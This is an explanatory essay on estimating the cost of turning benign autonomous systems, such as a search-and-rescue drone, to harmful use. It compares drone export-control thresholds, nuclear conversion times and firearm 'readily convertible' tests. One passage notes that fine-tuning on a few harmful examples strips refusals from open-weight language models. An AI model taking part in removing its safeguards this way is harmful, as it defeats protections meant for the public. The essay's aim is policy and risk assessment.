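# Measuring how easily a benign autonomous system can be turned to harm

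## What repurposing means and what there is to measure

Repurposing a system means putting it to a use its makers did not build it for. In debates about weapons, surveillance and artificial intelligence, the word nearly always refers to a harmful use. Autonomous systems are machines and programs that pursue a goal with little human steering. They come up often in those debates because a rescuer and an attacker may both want a system that can find and follow a person. Anyone deciding whether to sell, publish or release such a system needs some idea of how much effort it would take to turn it to harm.

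*EKF-Based Depth Camera and Deep Learning Fusion for UAV-Person Distance Estimation* (Šiktar, Ćaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue drone from the University of Zagreb that detects people in its camera image, compares a face with a reference photograph, and then tracks and follows the person who matches. In the outdoor test, that person carried a GPS device and sent a call for help. The drone flew to the coordinates, detected the person on camera and stayed 5 metres away while they walked, ran, crouched and lay down. A small onboard computer did all the processing, at 15 frames per second. The team's earlier version, described in *Autonomous UAV Navigation for Search and Rescue Missions Using Computer Vision* (2025), used a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone, and relied on a wireless link for its computing.

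A weapon aimed at individuals would need several of the same functions: finding a person, telling them from others and keeping contact as they move. The Zagreb drone has no means of injuring anyone, but it does have latent capacity, which is harmful performance that a system does not show as supplied but could reach after modification or a change of use. It is hard to say how much it has, because the person in the test cooperated and carried a beacon. The precise distance measurements, with average errors under 7 centimetres, came from an indoor set-up with a fixed camera, and the paper does not report how often the drone lost or misidentified the person outdoors. A rescue team can work without that figure for a while, but it is needed to estimate how the drone would perform against a person who is hiding.

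### The layers of an autonomous system

Five layers are enough to describe most autonomous systems, and the Zagreb drone has something in four of them.

| Layer | What belongs to it | In the Zagreb drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Sensors and the software that interprets them | Colour camera, depth camera, person detection |
| Navigation | Position, movement, keeping distance | GPS, flight controller, following at 5 metres |
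| Decision | Choosing what to act on, and how | Face match, choice of whom to follow |
| Physical effect | What the machine does to the world | Nothing beyond its presence |
| People and data | Operators, records, rules of use | Operator, reference photograph, call for help |

Sometimes a new use requires changing only one layer. *AeroDaaS* (2026) presents a drone platform that tracks a chosen vehicle in one application and searches for a person in a hazard vest in another. The two applications differ mainly in the software module that analyses the video. In war, the layer that changes is often the physical effect. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian forces using the same small drone frame as a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, depending on what they attach to it.

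Other conversions change several layers at once and may still be easy. Ukrainian firms build compact modules for target recognition and navigation that fit both flying drones and the turrets of ground vehicles. Each module is a chip with software and sometimes a camera. A buyer changes the sensing, navigation and decision layers with one module. Counting the layers that change is therefore a poor way to estimate how hard a conversion is.

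Sometimes a system is repurposed without changing any of its technical layers. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) collects cases of civilian AI used in conflict "with little or no modification", including a Palantir battlefield assistant that runs on publicly available language models. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, finds a less obvious example in drone swarms for disaster response, where software that picks out vulnerable people after a flood could also help someone looking for easy targets. The sensors, code and airframe are the same in both uses, and only the people and data around them change.

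The layers also help clarify the term "autonomous weapon." Under the US Department of Defense definition, which CSIS uses, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more human input after someone switches it on. Choosing a target belongs to the decision layer and attacking it to the physical effect. A drone that carries explosives while a person steers it all the way does not meet this definition but can kill just as well, so an evaluator who looks only for autonomous weapons will miss many harmful conversions.

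### Military, harmful and unintended

Technology of this sort is usually called "dual-use", a term with more than one meaning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives two. US export rules apply the term to items with both commercial and military or proliferation applications, while other writers apply it to anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) finds the same two meanings across the research literature. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of language-processing research, instead defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent, a definition that excludes harms nobody intended.

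Whether the user is military, whether anyone comes to harm, and whether the maker had the use in mind all vary independently. An army medical unit that borrows the Zagreb drone to look for wounded soldiers puts it to a military use that harms nobody. A stalker who sends a drone after a former partner does harm without any military connection, and may not have to build anything, since *Real-Time Visual Intelligence on Low-Cost UAVs* (2026) describes person-following as a ready module for cheap drones. Longo's own project, a Dutch programme called STEADFAST, develops swarms for soldiers and first responders together, so a soldier who flies one is using it as planned. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, likewise warn against equating military use with misuse.

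Repurposing difficulty is how hard it is to turn a benign system to harm. An evaluator who measures conversion to military use instead will count a medical unit that adapts the system and miss a stalker who does the same. The maker's intention matters a great deal for blame and contracts, but it has little bearing on how hard the conversion is. The measure also excludes accidents, because nobody is trying to cause harm in an accident.

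### Defining the cost

Repurposing cost is the least money, time, skill and equipment a given actor needs to bring a benign system up to a stated level of harmful performance. Write it as C(s, a, h), where s is the system, a the actor and h the harm threshold, meaning the level of harmful performance that the evaluator fixes in advance as the point at which the system counts as converted. For a surveillance drone, h might be keeping an unwilling person in view for ten minutes in eight trials out of ten. If R(s, a) is the set of routes open to the actor, and each route r uses resources k(r) and ends in performance P(r), then

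C(s, a, h) = the minimum of k(r) over all r in R(s, a) with P(r) ≥ h.

If no route reaches the threshold, the cost is infinite for that actor. Raising the threshold can rule out routes, so the cost either rises or stays the same. A newly published tool adds a route, which may lower the cost but can't raise it, so any figure needs a date. Because the cost is the minimum across all routes, an evaluator who converts a system for a certain sum has shown only that the cost is no higher than that sum. A cheaper route may exist that the evaluator never thought of.

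In the formula, k(r) is a list, and lists have no natural minimum. For example, one route may take less money but more time than another. Fields that have worked on similar problems for longer mostly keep the list. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*, a method for judging how well a civilian nuclear system resists diversion to weapons, has six measures: technical difficulty, cost, time, type of fissile material, probability of detection, and how efficiently inspectors can use their resources. Certifiers of secure computer products rate an attack by elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment, but not money (Ruiz Gualda, 2009, *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*). For AI models, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*,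 count compute, data and talent, and they aim to make harmful adaptation require so much of these that an adversary would rather start from scratch.

The list should also include the chance of success and the chance of detection, which interact. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and works one time in ten. An actor who can keep trying should expect to spend about $10,000 to succeed, while one who can try only once will probably spend $1,000 and get nothing. If each attempt also carries a 5% risk of discovery, ten attempts carry a risk of about 40%, which would stop many individuals but may not deter a state. Hiring someone to supply a missing skill also raises the risk of detection, because another person then knows about the plan.

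### Why the actor and the threshold must have names

The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that checks civilian nuclear programmes, has long used a fixed threshold called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The agency also estimates how long it would take to convert the material into the nuclear parts of a device, from 7 to 10 days for plutonium already in metal form to 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts. Anyone else would need much longer. The agency uses the estimates to decide how quickly its inspectors must notice a diversion, so it is prudent to assume a fast adversary.

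The reactor method also begins with the actor. Analysts write down the actor's objectives, capabilities and strategy before they estimate anything. They assume that the attempt takes place and leave its likelihood to national threat agencies. C(s, a, h) has the same limit. A low value means that an actor could easily convert the system, but it does not measure whether anyone wants to. In computer security, an evaluation under the rules of FMV, a Swedish certification body, gives assurance only against attackers of a stated level, on a scale from Basic to Beyond High.

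Which of two robots is cheaper to convert can depend on who is converting them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Robots P and Q are assessed against the same harm threshold. Converting P takes $3,000 in parts and 400 hours of specialist work, while converting Q takes $40,000 in equipment and 20 hours of the same work. A small group must hire specialists at $150 an hour, while a large organisation has them on staff at $30 an hour.

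| Invented figures | Robot P | Robot Q | Cheaper to convert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small group | $63,000 | $43,000 | Q |
| Large organisation | $15,000 | $40,600 | P |

A regulator who worries about small groups should examine Q more closely, and one who worries about large organisations should examine P more closely. Averaging the two rows would make P seem easier to convert, which is wrong for the small group. The $63,000 figure also assumes that a specialist will take the small group's money. If none will, the group's cost for P is infinite.

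### Open weights, fine-tuning and refusals

Much of the best evidence on conversion comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and answer queries over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model instead lets anyone download, run and alter the weights. Developers usually also train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with an attack. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to handle medical notes, and someone else can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals or add a harmful skill. Removing refusals can take only a small number of harmful examples, according to Tse, Galeev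 and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released.

For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover its potential harms after malicious fine-tuning. The difficulty of repurposing still depends on the actor. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's own. They note that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of repurposing comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But one actor's work can make repurposing easier for another. Once a professional team strips the safeguards from a model and posts the result, an ordinary user only has to download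 and run it. The same can happen with a drone's software, though not with its frame.

### Five views of how to judge it

People who have to judge such systems disagree about what to examine. One view is that evaluators should compare the system's technical properties, such as range or payload, with fixed limits on a control list. A second is that they should focus on the buyer and the buyer's intended use. A third is that experts should review the work before anyone publishes or releases it. A fourth is that evaluators should attempt the conversion and report the resources it required. A fifth is that they should count only marginal risk, the danger a system adds beyond what other available means already allow.

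## First view: judge the system by its technical properties

For decades, governments have controlled exports based on what the product is. They publish a control list of items that need an export licence because they meet stated technical parameters, and sellers check their products against it. On the first view, an evaluator can judge how easily a system can be turned to harm in the same way, from properties such as range and payload, before anyone knows who the buyer is.

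This approach has several advantages. Anyone can look up the parameters before designing a product. A customs officer can check a claimed flight time with a stopwatch, and a second officer should get the same result. The limits are the same for a start-up and an established manufacturer, so officials have little room to favour either. They can also find out whether a product could become a weapon without building one. Some physical properties limit harm whatever the buyer's skill. An aircraft that can lift 2 kilograms can't deliver a 500-kilogram bomb, so if the harm threshold is set that high, the repurposing cost is infinite until somebody rebuilds the aircraft.

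These advantages only help if the listed parameters are related to how hard a system is to convert. Drones are a good test because several lists cover them using different parameters.

### Range, payload and spray tanks

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement, dating from 1987, under which 35 governments restrict exports of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) places any complete drone that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres in Category I, the most sensitive class. A drone with that range but a smaller payload belongs to Category II. Governments apply a "strong presumption of denial" to Category I exports and decide Category II cases one by one, according to *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US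 agency that licenses dual-use exports. The MTCR guidelines apply to both armed and unarmed drones (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

The 500-kilogram payload threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) represented the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. The MTCR Handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that the regime also covers long-range drones with smaller payloads because chemical and biological weapons have no such minimum weight.

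The annex defines range as the greatest one-way distance the aircraft could fly with full tanks, in still air and on its most economical flight profile. Operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link do not reduce this figure, so a survey drone whose maker limits it in software to within 100 kilometres of its base could have an official range of several hundred. Payload is everything the aircraft can carry that does not keep it flying, so a camera or a removable parachute counts just as a bomb does.

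Governments also have to take account of the operator's ability to trade range for payload. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cargo drone can take off with 800 kilograms of fuel and payload combined, and burns 0.8 kilograms of fuel per kilometre. Its maker sells it to carry 300 kilograms over 625 kilometres, which looks like Category II. With 500 kilograms on board, it still has room for 300 kilograms of fuel, enough for 375 kilometres, so it belongs in Category I. More generally, if U is the combined mass in kilograms and b the fuel burned per kilometre, a payload p leaves a range of (U − p)/b, and the drone is in Category I whenever (U − 500)/b is at least 300. (This assumes that the airframe can hold the heavier load.)

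These definitions are a serious attempt to capture latent capacity, and they keep a maker from escaping control by advertising modest figures. But the only modifications they account for are loading the aircraft differently and ignoring its operating limits, both of which are easy. They don't measure how much work it would take to arm the aircraft or make it find a target.

The annex has a separate entry for drones that have a spraying system holding more than 20 litres, or that are designed or modified to carry one. It gives crop pesticides and cloud-seeding chemicals as examples of what such systems spray, and the worry is that the same equipment could spread something more harmful. This is the only entry for complete drones that mentions autonomy. To be covered, the drone must either have an autonomous flight control and navigation capability or be able to fly under human control beyond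 direct vision, so the entry treats autonomous and remotely piloted sprayers the same way.

Even some supporters of export control think the missile thresholds fit drones badly. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones. The United States has since added speed as a parameter of its own. Under the policy described in Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy FAQs*, officials review Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour case by case. Speed helps distinguish large surveillance aircraft from fast cruise missiles, but, like payload, it doesn't measure how hard a drone is to convert to harmful use.

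### What counts as "specially designed"

Many entries on control lists depend on wording as well as numbers. The MTCR annex, for example, uses phrases that differ in breadth. A part is "usable in" or "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for it, even if nobody ever adapted it. The annex's example is a military-grade memory circuit that would work in a guidance system. A part is "designed or modified" for a purpose if its development gave it properties that make it fit for that purpose, though it may have other uses. "Specially designed" is much narrower, and equipment meets that definition for a missile only if it has no other function or use.

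Almost no dual-use system could meet that last definition. A search drone has a use other than attack, so it is not specially designed for attack in the MTCR's sense.

US regulators use the same two words very differently from the MTCR, whose definition excludes any item with even one civilian use. In August 2026 they issued guidance on drones that may count as military aircraft. According to the law firm WSGR, officials want a drone reviewed for the stricter military entry if its maker added "at least one feature or capability" for a military customer that a civilian version would lack, "regardless of significance".

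Both versions depend on how the product came to be, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to change. If the maker fits a military radio to one of two identical drones, that drone may face stricter controls than the other, even if the other's buyer could install the same radio in an afternoon.

A few entries deal with conversion. The US list includes equipment specially designed to turn a manned aircraft into a drone, and the MTCR covers software for the same job. Here regulators control the missing part and don't need to estimate how hard the rest of the conversion is. The MTCR also puts any system that contains a Category I item in Category I, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". That exception is close to a test of how well a system resists conversion, but the annex sets no limit on the time or tools that separation may take.

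### How the US thresholds moved in 2026

For smaller drones, the main parameter is endurance, or how long they can stay in the air. This parameter comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) explains that the European Union builds its own list from this and other export control regimes. Sellers in many countries have therefore faced similar limits, but each government writes its own law, and the United States changed its drone thresholds twice in 2026.

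At the start of the year, the US entry covered non-military drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural vision. National-security controls applied to such a drone if it had an endurance of one hour or more, or if it had an endurance between 30 minutes and an hour and could take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour (25 knots). Exporters needed a licence to send a drone that met either condition anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

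The interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), took effect on 20 January. It allowed exporters to send drones with under an hour of endurance to most Wassenaar states without a licence. It also created a licence exception, with notification and reporting duties, for long-range cargo drones and agricultural sprayers going to close partners, as long as the aircraft could not carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The agency expected the changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

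The final rule, which took effect on 13 August, went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped wind-gust tolerance as a parameter and raised the endurance threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. It kept the controls that depend on the buyer, which cover military end uses and end users.

The table shows the effect on a non-military drone that flies beyond the operator's sight, has a range under 300 kilometres and carries no specially controlled sensors.

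| Endurance | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 minutes | No national-security control | No change | On the list, with anti-terrorism and military end-use controls only |
| 30 minutes to under 1 hour, stable in 25-knot gusts | Licence requirement except for Australia, Canada and the UK | No licence for most Wassenaar states | Anti-terrorism and military end-use controls only |
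| 1 hour to under 3 hours | Licence requirement except for Australia, Canada and the UK | No change | Anti-terrorism and military end-use controls only |
| 3 hours or more | Licence requirement except for Australia, Canada and the UK | No change | No change |

The rule that eased exports of drones that can fly for two hours also slightly tightened the treatment of those that can fly for only twenty minutes (top row). WSGR points out that these shorter-flying drones used to fall below every threshold but now appear on the list by name, so their sellers must check more carefully for military buyers in countries such as China.

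Drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more are still subject to missile controls whatever their payload, according to law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). National-security controls still apply to drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation equipment, however short their flights.

*BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) attributes the change to foreign sellers already offering drones as capable as those under control. That may well justify a new threshold, but it also means that the threshold doesn't indicate how easily a drone can be turned to harm. A search drone with two hours of endurance was under national-security controls on 12 August and free of them the next day, though arming it would have taken the same amount of work on both dates.

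### What the parameters leave out

Endurance is relevant to some harms, since a drone that can stay up for three hours can watch a house for three hours. It is less relevant to an attack at close range, because a drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour covers 10 kilometres in ten minutes, which is a third of the old endurance threshold. Wind tolerance measures whether a drone can work in bad weather, which mountain rescuers need as much as soldiers do. Range and payload measure how far a drone can fly and how much it can carry, and tank volume measures how much it can spray in one flight.

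None of these parameters measures autonomy. The US entry defines the operator as a person who "initiates or commands" the flight, so someone who steers by video and someone who presses a button once are both operators. Removing the Zagreb search drone's person detection, face matching and following, or making them far more reliable, would not move it across any of these thresholds. Of the five layers, the lists cover reach, load and some sensors in detail but largely ignore the decision layer.

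The MTCR annex has a particular gap in that it does not control software that is in the public domain or that the public can buy off the shelf and install without much help. A person-following module that a university posts online would normally fall outside the annex, although it would save many actors more work than another hour of battery life would.

The parameters don't measure how hard a system is to convert either. Imagine two drones that both fly for 40 minutes with the same payload. One has a standard mounting rail and software that any owner can rewrite, while the other has a sealed body and accepts only code signed by its maker. They would get the same classification, even though the first might take a weekend to convert and the second might take a specialist team several months.

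The August rule comes closest to addressing ease of repurposing when it explains why officials kept the sensor controls. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* quotes a passage in which officials worried that buyers would pick up cheap drones for their "high-performance, easily-removable payloads". Ease of removal does affect how hard a system is to repurpose. But the controls apply to a drone with the listed equipment however firmly the maker has attached it, and officials did not say how to measure "easily". They were also worried that buyers would move a camera to some other system, not that the drone itself would become a weapon.

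### Conversion time for nuclear material

A list can address conversion directly if it classifies items by how much work is still needed to turn them to harm. The IAEA's conversion times do this for nuclear material, with shorter times for material that is closer to finished weapon parts. The agency's standard goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion follow a similar order.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Standard detection goal |
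| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

An evaluator of drones or robots could borrow several features of this approach. The agency uses wide bands because it can't predict exact times. Inspectors only need to identify the material to look up its band, which keeps most of the convenience of a control list. The agency also states its assumptions about the actor and uses each band to decide how often to inspect. A similar table for drones might sort them by whether the owner can rewrite the flight software and whether the airframe already has a payload release, with bands of days, weeks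 or months based on trials.

The analogy's most serious limit is that software can be copied. Every batch of nuclear material has to go through the whole process, whereas a team that has written software for one drone can install it on the next in minutes. Suppose the programming takes 200 hours and each drone then takes one hour to set up. Converting one drone takes 201 hours, but converting a hundred takes 300, or three hours each. If the team publishes its software, a stranger may need only the one hour. Unlike the times in the IAEA's table, a conversion time for a drone therefore has to specify a number of units and a date.

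Assuming a fully prepared state is also a problem, because equipment and practice may be most of what a small group has to pay for. Someone who ignored these costs would rate many systems as easy to convert, even though they are hard to convert for most people who might try.

### When a part is "readily" a gun

US firearms law has a conversion test based on skill and equipment as well as time. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, as quoted in AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden-Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026). In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that applied this test to kits and to unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism. Sellers of products covered by the rule must have a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers.

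The rule defines "readily" as fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, but not necessarily the most efficient, quickest or easiest. Officials weigh eight factors to decide whether something meets this definition. *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (CAT Outdoors, 2026) lists the first four. All eight have counterparts for autonomous systems.

| Factor in the firearms rule | Counterpart for a drone or robot |
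| --- | --- |
| Time | Hours from delivery to a working conversion |
| Ease | How difficult each step is, and how often it fails |
| Expertise | Knowledge and skills the actor must have or hire |
| Equipment | Tools, computers and test space |
| Availability of parts | Whether the actor can get the missing hardware and software |
| Expense | Total spending |
| Scope | How much of the system has to change |
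| Feasibility | Whether the conversion damages the system or stops it working |

The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The majority pointed to a kit that a buyer could turn into a working pistol in perhaps half an hour, and it left harder cases for later. The justices decided only whether the ATF had the authority to issue the rule, as Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) explains. On 17 August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal trial judge in Texas, ruled that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms and was too vague to meet the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. He wrote that whether a piece of metal or plastic was "readily" convertible "is left to the subjective determination of the ATF".

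The ruling protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed, for some of its products, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation. The gun lobby group NRA-ILA welcomed the decision, but its *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word* (2026) describes the relief as limited to the parties. The rule stayed in force for everyone else when the judge ruled, but its longer-term future is unclear. AmmoLand, a firearms news site, reported in April 2026 that the ATF would leave the rule alone, but its *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) reported that the government was planning a rewrite.

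Of these legal tests, "readily" is the closest to repurposing cost. It covers money, time, skill and equipment. Two of its other factors, scope and feasibility, would improve most assessments of drones. An evaluator who considered them would record which layers have to change and exclude any conversion that leaves the drone unable to fly.

Applying the definition to autonomous systems would still require adding a harm threshold and a named actor, because it has neither. The threshold is needed because a converted drone may find its target only three times in ten, whereas a gun either fires or doesn't. The actor is needed because a conversion that takes a machinist half an hour may take a week for someone who has never used a drill.

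The judge's complaint about vagueness favours control lists, since a seller can check a drone against a three-hour endurance limit in advance but can't predict how eight unweighted factors will be balanced. An evaluator could avoid this vagueness by putting numbers on the factors. A drone might count as readily convertible if two people with stated skills could bring it up to the harm threshold within 40 hours and for less than $2,000. Sellers would know the limits, although some would surely design products to fall just outside them. They still couldn't tell from a data sheet whether a product was readily convertible, because somebody would have to attempt the conversion and time it.

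## Second view: judge the buyer and the intended use

On the second view, an evaluator should look beyond the machine to who the buyer is, what they want the product for and whether the order fits their explanation. Someone with enough money and skill can turn almost any vehicle, camera or program to harm, but almost none of the buyers will. In *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000), then an analyst at the US Commerce Department, described licensing rules that depend on who will use a product and for what purpose, not on what the product can do.

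An example with invented numbers shows the case for judging the buyer. The chance that a sale leads to harm is the chance that the buyer intends harm, multiplied by the chance that such a buyer succeeds. Suppose 90% of hostile buyers could convert one drone to harmful use and only 30% could convert another. Switching drones then changes the risk by a factor of three. Suppose also that one mountain rescue service in 100,000 is a front for a hostile buyer, compared with one in 20 new trading firms with no premises. The risk then differs by a factor of 5,000 between the two kinds of buyer. How easily a drone can be repurposed affects only the chance of success, so on numbers like these an evaluator learns far more about the risk by examining the buyer than by examining the drone.

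A parameter on a control list determines whether a sale needs a licence, but officials then tend to grant or refuse the licence based on the end use and the end user, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *The national implementation of export controls*. Supporters of the second view would extend this scrutiny to unlisted products.

### How Iraq's purchases changed the rules

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its suspected end use or end user. According to Nilsson, American officials began to realise in the 1970s that ordinary goods, which normally needed no licence, could help others build weapons of mass destruction. In the early 1980s the United States introduced its first catch-all, which covered only nuclear end uses.

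The wider version of this view followed the war over Kuwait. On 1 July 1990 Cocom, the Western allies' committee for restricting exports to the Soviet bloc, dropped its controls on thirty categories of equipment. A month later US troops faced an Iraqi arsenal that included imported missiles and chemical weapons, as the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* recounts.

A sale to Iraq that summer showed what a list could miss. Iraq had ordered four industrial furnaces, supposedly to make artificial limbs for people injured in war. The Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* reports that the furnaces far exceeded what that purpose required and would have made an excellent production line for atomic bomb and missile parts. Because the July changes had removed the usual controls, the White House had to step in, and it stopped the shipment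 when the furnaces were already in their crates. The American rule on nuclear end uses was already in force but had not stopped the sale by itself.

Governments responded by adding controls based on use. The United States extended its catch-all to chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In December 1990 Britain made it an offence to export goods without a licence if the exporter "knows or suspects" that they are for chemical or biological weapons, and in 1991 it added nuclear weapons and missiles. Hansard's *HC Deb 26 November 1992* (1992) records a minister's written answer setting out these changes. A Foreign Office paper in NonPro Archive's *Pages 3-7 from FCO 177-1346* (2023) shows that, after the Soviet Union broke up, British officials were also considering catch-all clauses as an option for the main exporting countries. The EU adopted its first common regime in December 1994.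 British regulations that followed, *1995 No. 271* (1995), describe the weapons uses in almost the same words as current EU law.

The Iraqi case is weaker support for this view than its supporters suggest. The US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. The department's records listed the Iraqi buyer and the claimed end use for each licence. Officials had much of the evidence that this view recommends using, and they approved the sales anyway. Their trust in the buyer's account was a weakness in the system, as were unlisted goods.

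Even a good catch-all does not make a weapons programme impossible. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that export controls can't completely block proliferation but do make it harder.

### The triggers in EU law

Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) contains the main EU rules. It requires a licence for every dual-use item on a common list, and Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 cover items not on the list.

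Article 4 can require a licence for an item intended for any of three uses. The first is in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or in missiles that can deliver them. The second is a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The third is as a part for military equipment exported illegally from the EU.

| Trigger | What has to be true | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | The national authority has told the exporter that the item is or may be for one of these uses | The exporter needs a licence |
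| Aware | The exporter knows that the item is for one of these uses | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| Suspicion | The exporter has grounds for suspecting that the item is or may be for one of these uses | The exporter needs a licence, in member states that have adopted this trigger |

An authority can act on a possibility, but an exporter has a duty to notify only when it knows what the buyer intends. The first two triggers therefore don't require an exporter with strong doubts but no proof to notify the authority. The suspicion trigger covers that case. By May 2026, 15 of the 27 member states had adopted it, and Belgium had done so in Flanders and Wallonia. The other 11, including Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, had not (European Commission, *Information Note*, 2026).

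Suppose a company sold the University of Zagreb's search drone, and a firm in an embargoed country ordered 200 but would not say which rescue service they were for. Croatia has adopted the suspicion trigger, so a Croatian seller with grounds to suspect a covered use would need a licence. If the drone was not on any list and no sanctions applied, a German seller with the same order could ship the drones unless it knew of such a use or the authorities had contacted it.

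Even the Croatian seller would have to work out whether the suspected use counts as "military end-use", which Article 4 defines as building an item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. Under this definition, a drone that soldiers turn into a bomber is probably covered, but one that they fly unaltered to look for targets may not be. The military trigger applies only if the destination is under an arms embargo.

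Article 5 applies the same triggers as Article 4 to unlisted surveillance technology that buyers may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It also refers to the exporter's "due diligence findings", a phrase that does not appear in Article 4. Only nine member states, plus Belgium in part, have extended Article 5 to cases where the exporter only suspects such use.

Articles 9 and 10 allow national measures. A member state can require a licence for an unlisted item, or ban its export, on grounds of public security or human rights, as Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains. Some governments use this power to publish national control lists. Other member states can then impose licence requirements on the same items, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). These lists combine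 the first two views, because a state justifies them by the harm it fears but applies them by product type.

### Red flags and the duty to look

US law relies more heavily on the seller's judgement. The catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the export regulations, which includes a section on drones and rockets, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*. Exporters need a licence for any item, listed or not, if they know it will help make, operate or maintain a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries. The same applies to drones of any range, anywhere in the world, if they are for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, with an exception for some allied nuclear programmes.

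The section also requires a licence if the item is for a drone in one of those countries and the exporter can't determine the drone's range or whether it will carry such weapons. Normally, a lack of information is a reason to let a sale go ahead.

Nilsson explains that "know" in these rules includes having reason to believe that a buyer will use the item in a weapons programme, so the American standard covers much of what EU law divides between awareness and suspicion. Officials can also inform an exporter that a sale poses an unacceptable risk, but the exporter has to comply with the rules even if officials have said nothing.

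The Commerce Department helps sellers judge buyers by publishing examples of red flags, signs that a customer may not be genuine. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. Iraq's furnaces raised the same kind of doubt because their capacity did not match the stated purpose. Spotting such a mismatch takes some technical knowledge, since the seller has to know roughly what a bakery or a limb workshop needs.

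The rule on military end uses is narrower. As of December 2024, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covered only items on a supplementary list for several countries, including China. A seller who knew that a Chinese army unit wanted an unlisted product would not have needed a licence under this rule.

British practice now depends on where in the country the exporter is. When the UK left the EU regime at the end of 2020, it kept *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), under which the Secretary of State now informs exporters. This regulation is the predecessor of the current EU law and predates the EU's separate catch-all for surveillance technology. Northern Ireland still follows certain EU rules, according to HM Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*, so firms in Belfast and Birmingham may face different tests for the same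 product.

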